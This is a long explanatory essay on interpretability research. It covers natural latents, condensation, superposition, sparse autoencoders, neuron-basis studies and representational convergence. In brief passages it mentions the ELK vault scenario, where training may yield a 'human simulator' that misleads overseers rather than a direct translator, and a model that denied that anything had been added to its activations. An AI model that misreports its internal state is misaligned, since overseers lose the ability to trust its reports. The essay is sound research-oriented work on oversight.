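When Othello players choose random legal moves, the guarantee does not cover the full board, because the board is not a natural latent between past and future moves. The board and whose turn it is together mediate between them, and the past moves determine the board completely, but the future moves do not. With one square left, for instance, the rest of the game reveals little more than whether somebody can move there. Even a perfect predictor could therefore treat boards with the same possible continuations as one. Vafa and colleagues found a cruder version of this merging in real networks.

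### How much error the guarantee allows

Exact natural latents are rare because they require the observables to obey an exact constraint, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and to be otherwise independent. Wentworth and Lorell therefore prove a version that allows for error, measured in bits of entropy. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a quantity, and a fair coin flip has one bit. If Bob's latent mediates between the observables with an error of at most ε_med bits, and each observable leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

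In the worked example, Carol starts out considering every bias of a coin from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Bob's latent is the bias, which mediates exactly between the two batches, so ε_med is zero. Alice's latent is the median of the first batch. You can read it exactly from the first batch and can usually infer it from the second, since the two medians tend to differ only when the coin is nearly fair.

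Averaged over all biases, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. A rough estimate confirms this. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so the median is in doubt only for coins within 0.03 of fair, which are 6% of the total. The uncertainty for those coins is nearly one bit, which makes the average over all coins about 0.06 bits.

The theorem then implies that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits (2 × 0.058) of uncertainty about the median, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows nothing. Counting the two redundancy errors separately lowers the limit to 0.058, because the first batch contributes no error. Calculating the uncertainty directly gives about 0.04 bits, so the general bound is correct but loose.

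Translation doesn't work nearly as well in the other direction. The two batches share nearly 4 bits of information, and the median can carry at most 1 bit, so it is far from mediating between them. Someone who knows only the median can't recover the bias.

An error of a few hundredths of a bit can still allow serious failures, because entropy is an average and rare failures hardly affect it. Suppose two cameras watch ARC's vault. On one night in 1,000, a thief takes the diamond and fools both cameras, and on every other night each recording truthfully shows whether the diamond is there. Either recording then leaves only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the diamond, much less than the error in the coin example. Bob could use "the recordings show a diamond" as his latent and stay within the theorem's limit, while being wrong every time the thief fools the cameras.

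### What the agents must already share

Alice and Bob must agree on the probabilities of both observables, even in the approximate version of the theorem, which relaxes only the other conditions. They can disagree about everything else, so a person and a much better predictor could still share a concept that applies where both predict equally well. But people mostly want to question a predictor about cases that it predicts better than they do.

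The agents must also divide the world into the same observables. Demski (2026), in *Condensation and relevance*, describes the hope as starting from agreement on something objective, such as scientific instrument readings, and deriving shared abstract concepts from it. Chan and colleagues doubt that this starting point is neutral. They imagine two particles whose positions are always both positive or both negative, so either position reveals the sign they share. However, physicists often describe a pair of particles by its centre of mass and the distance between its members. The centre of mass still reveals the sign but the distance doesn't, so the two variables no longer share that information, even though the description is just as complete.

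Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours one way of dividing the world, into patches of space and time that mostly affect their neighbours. An animal's senses don't by default deliver a mixture of five distant patches. Chan and colleagues were not persuaded, because the centre of mass is a reasonable variable. Locality seems a good reason to expect agreement between systems with cameras or bodies, but it is less clearly relevant to a language model, whose observations are tokens in a text rather than places in space.

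Some critics think that even temperature depends on an observer's choices. Treating a gas as having a temperature means ignoring where each molecule is, and on this view the observer decides what to ignore. Deriving the laws of heat from mechanics also takes an extra assumption about the universe's initial state. The critics accept the theorem but deny that the important variables in nature will generally satisfy its conditions. Wentworth maintains that temperature is a natural variable because of how the gas behaves, regardless of who observes it. The gas's chaotic motion erases all information useful for prediction except quantities like its energy, volume and number of particles.

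In the theorem, the observer chooses the size and spacing of the chunks. These choices matter at the extremes, because one molecule reveals little about the temperature and neighbouring chunks may stay correlated, but they hardly matter across a wide range in between. A cubic micrometre of room air contains about 25 million molecules, enough to determine the temperature from their speeds to within about 0.02%. Any larger chunk would give practically the same value. Wentworth therefore seems to be right about gases in containers.

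It is harder to say the same about everyday concepts. A reader of *Natural Latents: The Concepts* objected that explanations of the theory tend to start from the conclusion that dogs are things and work backwards. Thermodynamics started from the observation that heat moves things and developed its concepts later. A convincing case for "dog" would have to start from variables chosen without dogs in mind.

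### A function that nobody can compute

Even if Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, computing that function may be infeasible. Chan and colleagues give the example of a one-way permutation, which scrambles a message in a way that is easy to perform but practically impossible to undo. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original, so it translates perfectly by the theorem's standard, but it is useless to anyone who needs to read it. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) similarly argues that information theory can specify what a representation preserves but not how its parts are organised for reasoning.

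Wentworth fully accepted this criticism in 2023 and said addressing it was his main line of work at the time. The 2025 theorem still measures only information. Training probably prevents the worst cases, since a network gains nothing from a variable that its own later layers can't decode. But a code those layers can decode may be very hard for people to find.

The theorem also does not specify which of Bob's variables to use. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to which latents. ARC's direct translator is the kind of function the theorem guarantees, but training might produce the human simulator instead.

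### Would different learners use the same latents?

The theorem concerns what Bob's latent determines but not which concepts he uses. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal arguments for why a learner might use natural latents. A natural latent contains the least information that can mediate between the observables, so a system with limited capacity has a reason to use it when predicting one from the other. It also contains the most information that every observable reveals, so it suits a system that must work when some of its inputs are missing.

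Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues that shared concepts come mostly from similarities between the learners. He imagines a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels, where an agent moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. The agent scores a point for each pixel that ends up black in the top half or white in the bottom half. An agent with unlimited memory could store a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels, whereas one that needs a short program would use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". If the game instead rewarded black pixels in the central four-by-four square and white ones around the rim, the second agent would need "centre" and "rim". Harwood concludes that two systems must have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals before we can expect them to share concepts, which greatly weakens the claim that a wide variety of minds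 will share them.

Wentworth replied that he agreed only about surroundings. He argued that different senses delay convergence but that capable systems overcome the difference, as people did when they learned to use radio and infrared. He accepted that the hypothesis would be false if capable systems with different goals or constraints failed to converge. However, the goals must be broad enough to require general abilities, because a narrow agent may need only a few of the natural abstractions around it.

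Harwood's grid isn't a good test of this. Its pixels start in random colours, so no part of it carries information about any other part, and its only natural latent is a constant. The concept "top half" comes entirely from the scoring rule, so the example does show that goals can create concepts that aren't natural latents. A network may have many of these in addition to the natural ones.

Deciding between these views requires experiments on trained networks. In 2023, Chan and colleagues complained that no major experiments had appeared almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. Wentworth answered that he had run small checks on networks that classify handwritten digits, and that he preferred finding the right theory to producing defensible results. Other researchers have since measured the similarity between networks on a much larger scale.

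The claim about people is most doubtful for human values. Some critics expect concepts such as love and humour to come easily to people because of how human minds are built, and less easily to other minds, which is close to Yudkowsky's view. Training on human writing does strongly reward a network for learning what people find funny. But a natural latent has to be recoverable from separate parts of the world, and some of what a goal must specify, such as an answer to the carbon-14 question, may not be recoverable from any part. Wentworth expects natural abstractions to hold up, but he has put the chance that they will make AI systems aligned by default at only about 10%.

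### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that all the observables share, but most scenes have structure at several levels. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with many latents at once. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory using an information desk that keeps its answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions together, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, and the less text the clerk has to fetch in total, the better.

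Ordinary compression would pack everything into one dense notebook, which the clerk would have to fetch every time. A separate notebook for each question would repeat whatever the answers have in common. The most efficient method is to write each piece of shared information once and tag it with exactly the questions that need it. In the formal theory, the questions are variables that are given and serve as the observables, the notebooks are latents, and entropy measures the amount of text.

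*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) works through a small case in which a fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two possibilities for that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". This makes four bits in total, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. The table shows how many bits it takes to answer questions about different words under three arrangements.

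| Arrangement | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word stored whole | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic tagged with all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic tagged with words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

When the topic has all three tags, the number of bits read to answer any question equals the entropy of the answer, which is the minimum possible. Eisenstat calls this arrangement a perfect condensation. If the topic lacks the tag for word 1, the notebook for that word has to repeat the topic, and answering any question that involves word 1 and another word requires reading the topic twice.

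Eisenstat's main result is that if two agents have perfect condensations of the same variables, their collections of latents for any group of those variables determine each other. A group's collection contains every latent tagged with all of the group's members. For words 1 and 2, the collection is just the topic, so every perfect condensation must contain the topic in some form. The agents may still divide the information within a collection differently.

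Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation*, show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result, in which one latent has all the tags. Conversely, an approximate condensation provides an approximate natural latent for any group of the variables. In general this latent is only a weak one, meaning that it can be recovered from the variables when any one of them is left out.

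A perfect condensation is possible only if every variable by itself reveals all the latents tagged with it, as each word reveals the topic. Demski notes that some data don't allow even an approximate version. The conclusion is also weaker when condensations are only nearly perfect. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, reports that two such condensations should match latent for latent if the sets of tags are different enough. Otherwise, a small group of one agent's latents determines each of the other's. For instance, two agents might summarise a long random walk by recording the walker's position at different moments. No single record of one agent corresponds to a record of the other, but a few of one agent's records together give a good estimate of any of the other's. People and a network could similarly understand the same events without sharing a single concept.

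Condensation shares some of the weaknesses of natural latents. The agents must start from the same given variables. The theory also ignores how much computation the clerk needs to follow the instructions in the notebooks, so a perfectly condensed notebook could still be in a code that nobody could break.

Kirchner has made a first attempt to apply the theory to trained networks. He used the condensation score to grade methods of extracting concepts from activations. One of these was the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the autoencoder got 86% of the way to the ideal score. In another task, the shared information was which of 50 words had come first. An older method, principal component analysis, did better on this task because the autoencoder had split the one concept into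 many, with separate features for words like "gym" and "pen". Kirchner didn't test Eisenstat's main result, that two good condensations find the same concepts. He suggests training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether their concepts agree.

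## When is a strange-looking network only using an unfamiliar code?

The theorems about shared latents don't specify how a network stores a latent, so a network could have exactly the concepts people have and still look strange inside. The best-known example is a neuron (a unit that computes one of the numbers in a layer's activations) in the image classifier InceptionV1. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that this neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

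The neuron responds to both a tabby and the front of a van, which could mean that the network has an alien category containing both. To find out whether the images shared a feature, the team adjusted an image step by step to excite the neuron as strongly as possible. They got eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". They called neurons like this polysemantic. Such neurons make a network hard to trace, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 pairs of meanings.

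"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" explains polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things such as cats and cars, by superposition, the storing of many concepts in few neurons. One neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. The next layer has no separate car neuron and seems to spread the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers could still tell which was present, as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. On this account, the network has ordinary concepts of cats and cars, and the odd category that combines them is a by-product of how it stores them. Someone who studied English by asking what words with R as their third letter have in common would find an equally odd category, containing "car", "bird" and "mercy".

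### Five features in two neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks do store features this way. They trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct all five. The two numbers are h = Wx and the reconstruction is ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where x is the list of features, W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of arrows, with the arrows in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

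Suppose each feature in the pentagon is either on (1) or off (0), and the five arrows have length 1 and lie 72 degrees apart, with feature 1's arrow pointing along the first neuron's axis. In the table, the two neuron columns give each neuron's value when only that row's feature is on. The other columns give the reading along that feature's direction for three inputs.

| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron | Reading, 1 on | Reading, 1 and 2 on | Reading, 1 and 3 on |
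|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.309 | 0.191 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.951 | 0.309 | 1.309 | 0.618 |
| 3 | −0.809 | 0.588 | −0.809 | −0.5 | 0.191 |
| 4 | −0.809 | −0.588 | −0.809 | −1.618 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0.309 | −0.951 | 0.309 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The first neuron is positive for features 1, 2 and 5. If the features are, in order, cats, cars, dogs, boats and trees, the neuron responds to cats, cars and trees, which looks like a bizarre concept.

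Reading along a feature's direction means multiplying each neuron's value by that feature's entry for the neuron and adding the results. When one feature is on alone, this gives 1 along its own direction, 0.309 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along the directions of its two neighbours, and −0.809 along the other two. A threshold of 0.309, which the network can apply through b, removes every reading except the active feature's. The method also works when two neighbours, such as cats and cars, are on together.

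It fails for features 1 and 3. Their arrows add up to an arrow of length 0.618 that points exactly along feature 2, so a picture of a cat and a dog is read as a car. If features could vary in strength, no method could correct this from the two neurons alone, because a faint car would produce the same two numbers.

Such collisions matter less when features are rare. If each feature is on in one input in ten, independently of the others, then two or more are on in about 8% of inputs. If each is on in one input in a hundred, this falls to 0.1%. Real networks also have room for far more features. A layer with n neurons has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Two random directions among 4,096 neurons typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.016, so features along them interfere very little.

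Superposition doesn't guarantee that a network represents every concept. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes networks that overlap their features and still leave some out. A better way of decoding the network can't recover a missing feature, so its absence is a real gap in the network's ontology.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. If a network stores two features in two neurons, along directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

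### What sparse autoencoders recover

In the pentagon example the directions are known in advance, but in a trained network someone has to find them. Sparse autoencoders try to do this from a large sample of activations. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the standard form, which turns the activations h into a longer list z and then turns z back into an approximation ĥ:

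z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The function σ makes most entries of z zero and none of them negative. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and together the columns are the dictionary. Training minimises the loss

‖h − ĥ‖² + α L(z),

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and the second discourages the use of many entries at once. The simplest choice of L adds up the entries of z, and α sets how much that counts. A popular variant called TopK instead keeps a fixed number of the largest entries.

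On the pentagon, an autoencoder with five entries does best by finding the five original directions if features are rarely on together, because most inputs then need only one entry. Finding those directions doesn't fix the collision, though. For a cat with a dog, the simple penalty is 2 for the true description but only 0.618 for 0.618 of a car, which fits just as well.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) had already compared autoencoders in much the way Kirchner suggests. The autoencoders saw the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the entries of two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if the directions that detect it and the directions that write it both matched with a cosine of at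 least 0.7. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 entries shared 42% of their features on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and two of 131,000 entries shared 30% on Llama 3 8B. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in no other run.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses. Dictionaries overlapped more after longer training and less when they were larger. Autoencoders with the simple penalty agreed more than TopK ones.

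Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an older language model, each with a dictionary of 16,384 entries. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though the looser matching rule and smaller dictionaries make this hard to compare with the earlier figures. Most features reappeared almost always or almost never. The unstable ones tended to respond to surface details such as particular strings of letters, and removing them damaged GPT-2's predictions far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Together, the unstable features also occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. The autoencoders apparently described this region with different axes, as two maps of the same field might use different grids. So a strange feature that appears in only one dictionary is poor evidence of a strange concept in the network.

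Dictionary size is another arbitrary choice. In a larger dictionary, several specific features may replace one general feature. Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that dictionary entries therefore aren't basic units of analysis. Paulo and Belrose describe a related fault, in which a feature for words beginning with L doesn't activate on "lion" because a specific feature for "lion" activates instead. The general feature then has exceptions that don't fit any sensible concept, although the network itself may represent first letters correctly.

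Autoencoders also leave some of the activations unexplained. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the activations at one layer of a language model with the reconstruction from one of the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced the model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, as much computation. The unexplained part therefore mattered a great deal, and we can't tell from the autoencoder's dictionary whether the concepts in that part are familiar.

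Finally, some features span several directions instead of one. *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, collects examples such as months arranged in a circle and years along a curve. In one language model, words lay along a curve according to how well they rhyme with "-ore", running from "door" through "car" to "wire". The sparse autoencoder used 23 features to rebuild this curve, and their automatic labels mentioned "Horde" in fantasy games, the parties in legal opinions and the sides of triangles. The labels seem unrelated, but the curve as a whole represents rhyme, a familiar concept.

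Treating a curve as a line can also spoil interventions. In a small network trained to predict images of a car in a valley, Goodfire's researchers changed the activations along the curve that encoded the car's position, and the predicted car moved smoothly. When they moved the activations in a straight line between two positions instead, the picture became garbled or the car jumped elsewhere. But circles needn't rule out linear methods altogether. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) note in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a linear feature can have two dimensions, and a circle of months fits in a plane.

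### Did the neurons need untangling?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped introduce superposition as an explanation of InceptionV1, withdrew that explanation. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) argues that he and his colleagues had misread their main examples. He now says the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The 2020 paper had ruled out such a shared feature. If this new account is right, the neuron detects an ordinary shape that people had missed, not an alien category or a mixture. Cammarata also now says that nothing later in the network reads the car signal back out of the dog neurons it is spread over.

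He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%. Versions spanning a 300-fold range in size were also mostly readable. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had neurons for specific kinds. If superposition were the cause, with unrelated concepts sharing neurons for lack of space, the smallest networks should have had the strangest neurons. These results are therefore good evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's hard-to-interpret neurons.

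For language models, Cammarata's evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Its neurons can take positive or negative values, and he counts each sign, or "pole", separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, but warns that the percentages depend on the activation threshold and on what counts as a single job.

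Some odd combinations of inputs make sense once we know their history. One neuron first detected "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the human neuron famous for responding to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, which also responded to Lisa Kudrow. The paper takes this as evidence that neurons represent several concepts at once, but the two women starred in the same television series, so the neuron could equally represent one concept with an offshoot.

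Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, later studied another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some groups of its neurons for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in those groups to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then described individual neurons, and a judge model given only a description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The team found that most neurons have one dominant role, though they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features.

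In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. Each neuron in a language model multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, a running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to.

To put these vectors into words they used the J-lens, a method that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It calculates how a small change in the activations at one layer would change the final layer's activations, at the same token and later ones, and averages this over many prompts:

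J = E[∂h_final / ∂h_layer].

Multiplying an activation vector by J and then applying the model's output weights gives a ranked list of tokens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes the top tokens as what the activation is disposed to make the model say across contexts, rather than in one particular context.

Shone and Dunlap tested their readings by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

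One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows how much the change of viewpoint matters. It adds "John" to answers about who wrote the fourth Gospel and about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. If we looked only at the topics, the neuron would seem to represent a very alien category containing just those two things.

These findings don't rule out superposition. The same Llama model has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 neurons, and they add their vectors to a residual stream of only 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 of those vectors can be mutually perpendicular, so most of them have to overlap with others. Each neuron can still have a clear function, even though the stream that connects them receives vectors in far more directions than it has dimensions.

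It is also unclear how far the results carry over to the largest models. In Newsroom America's account, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. The share of neurons a model needed for each token fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. An overseer would therefore have more to read in a larger model even if every neuron were clear.

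Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to break networks down completely into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, attributes the change mainly to the need for methods that help with safety work soon.

### Telling a code from a concept

Some strangeness disappears when one rewrites the network without changing what it computes. Yao and colleagues argue that any measurement such a rewrite would change describes how the network was written down, not the model itself. In a simple case from Elhage and colleagues, one multiplies each word's list of numbers in the residual stream by an invertible matrix and puts the inverse into the weights that follow. This changes all the numbers but not the outputs, so it means nothing if the seventeenth number in each list seems to track an absurd category. A neuron with its own nonlinear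 step can't be mixed with others as freely, so an odd neuron deserves more investigation than an odd number in the residual stream.

Next, we can check whether the rest of the network treats the grouped items alike. In the pentagon, cars and trees both give the first neuron a value of 0.309, but the second neuron is at 0.951 for cars and −0.951 for trees. If later layers use that difference, the network has two concepts that share a neuron. If nothing later distinguishes cars from trees, the grouping is part of the network's ontology, like the groups of Othello boards that allow the same next moves.

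A proposed common factor also has to predict new cases. If the cat-and-car neuron detects a V, then a bare V on a blank background should activate it, and covering the V in a picture of a cat should weaken its response. *Zoom In* reports tests of this kind on neurons that detect curves. The team drew artificial curves at many angles and rotated photographs. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it largely reproduced the behaviour of the original neurons.

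The same methods worked on neurons that nobody had expected, which respond to fine detail on one side of an area and smooth texture on the other. They seem to help find the edges of objects against a blurred background. These neurons looked strange because the concept itself was unfamiliar, though it can be explained in a sentence.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) adds controls for models that read computer code. It recommends comparing a construct in its proper role with the same token in another role, matching the surrounding code, and measuring how a neuron behaves on ordinary code. For example, a neuron that detects loops should respond to "for" at the start of a loop but not in a comment. Without this comparison, researchers could mistake a neuron that detects only the word for one that detects loops.

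Training a larger version of the network also helps distinguish an unfamiliar code from an unfamiliar concept. Elhage and colleagues tentatively define a feature as a property to which any sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They chose this over defining features as things people can understand, which would have excluded alien concepts. If cats and cars share a neuron in the smaller network but get separate neurons in the larger one, the smaller network probably mixed them because it had too few neurons. A grouping that persists across sizes and random seeds, and that later layers use as a unit, is a much better candidate for an unfamiliar concept. But failing to decode a grouping is weak evidence that the concept is unfamiliar, as the relabelling of Othello-GPT's board showed.

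### When the label is readable and the concept isn't

People can make the opposite mistake of assuming that a feature with a readable label represents a human concept. The label usually describes the inputs that activate the feature most strongly, but the network may also depend on weaker activations.

The 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues report is weaker evidence here than it sounds, because random text is easy to tell apart from the passages that activate a neuron most strongly. Suppose a description is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires, and the neuron fires in one passage in 1,000. In 1,000 passages, the description would give about 50 false alarms for one correct detection. In a harder test, the team switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based on its description. In the range of strong activations, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable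 damage, leaving about a quarter that the description didn't account for.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the related problem of which prompts researchers use. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations unlike the training data, and a description that fits ordinary text may not fit those.

Plausible labels can even come from networks that have learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Heap and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and still got features with sensible-looking explanations. The explanations evidently look sensible partly because the text itself has structure.

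Making a network more readable may also hide the parts that remain unreadable. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarises an earlier experiment in which changing the nonlinear step raised the share of neurons that people could quickly interpret from 35% to 60%. The researchers warned that the change might have made some of the remaining features harder to find.

The J-lens is biased towards readable labels because it can only output tokens. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that it accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. Viswanath, an interpretability researcher, split concept vectors into the part that the J-lens covers and the part it doesn't, then added each part separately to the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The part outside the J-lens still affected the model, even when the model denied that anything had been added.

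In ARC's vault example, a feature labelled "theft" might respond strongly to broken glass and masked figures, and weakly to a pattern in the camera signal that no person would recognise. The label would fit every theft that people had seen. But if the predictor used the weak response to forecast the video after a more sophisticated theft, anyone who read only the strong activations would miss that case.

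## Do separately trained networks converge on the same representations?

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that very different learners will arrive at the same concepts. If this were true of trained networks, a translation worked out for one network would help with the next. The shared concepts might not be human ones, but they would probably not be accidents of a single training run.

Matching individual features is a poor test of convergence, because even two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network produce dictionaries that only partly overlap. Researchers therefore mostly measure representational similarity, which is how closely two networks agree in the way they arrange the same inputs. For example, if each network has similar activations for a spaniel and a terrier, and very different ones for a truck, the networks are alike in that respect, even if no neuron in one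 matches a neuron in the other.

### Two scores that can disagree

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the whole arrangement. Researchers record both networks' activations for the same n inputs and subtract each network's average. For every pair of inputs, they multiply the two lists of activations entry by entry and add up the results, which gives a large number if the lists are similar. This fills an n-by-n table for each network. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. If the rows of X and Y hold the centred activations, the score is

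CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 when the tables are identical apart from an overall scale. The networks can have different numbers of neurons, and rotating either one's activation space changes nothing, so CKA ignores differences of code like the one Chawla and colleagues found between two Othello boards.

Mutual nearest neighbours is a more local score. For each input, researchers find the k other inputs with the closest activations in each network and calculate the fraction that the two networks share. The score is the average of this fraction over all inputs. Unrelated networks would score about k/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs.

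A small example shows how far apart the scores can be. Suppose two networks each place six pictures along a line.

| Network | Cat | Dog | Car | Van | Oak | Pine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

Every picture has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the neighbour score with k = 1 is perfect. But CKA is only 0.25, because the animals are at one end of the line in A and in the middle in B. Conversely, if two networks both placed animals far from vehicles but ordered the animals differently, CKA would be close to 1 and the neighbour score could be low.

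### The Platonic hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim of convergence. It proposes that networks trained on different data, for different tasks, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real objects. Pictures and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that large enough networks recover the reality that produces them.

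Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks by looking at each image's neighbours, the other images to which a network gave the most similar activations. Networks that did well on a standard set of visual tasks produced similar neighbours, while the weak ones differed from the strong ones and from each other. The team then gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision networks and the captions to language models, and checked whether pictures with similar activations had captions with similar activations. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision networks, even though many of those networks had never processed any text.

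The highest score was about 0.16. With k = 10, a picture and its caption had on average about 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours in common. Chance would give about 0.01, so the overlap is real, but most neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference between the networks.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves networks less room to differ. Larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions, which rules out many of the complicated ones a large network could otherwise learn.

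They also prove convergence in an idealised world. Events happen in sequence, and each kind of data, such as pictures or words, records every event without loss. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from random pairs. With enough data and capacity, and under some mild conditions, its activations f satisfy

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant,

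where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If thunder occurs near lightning eight times as often as chance would predict, the fraction is 8 whether the network learns from pictures or from words. Both networks therefore end up with the same table of similarities.

The proof assumes that data record events without loss, which real data don't do. Huh and colleagues point out that words may never fully convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to put in a picture. They expect such gaps to limit how similar two networks can become. In a preliminary test, longer and more detailed captions raised the score.

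### Wide and deep networks look alike by chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways in which larger networks get higher similarity scores without having more similar representations.

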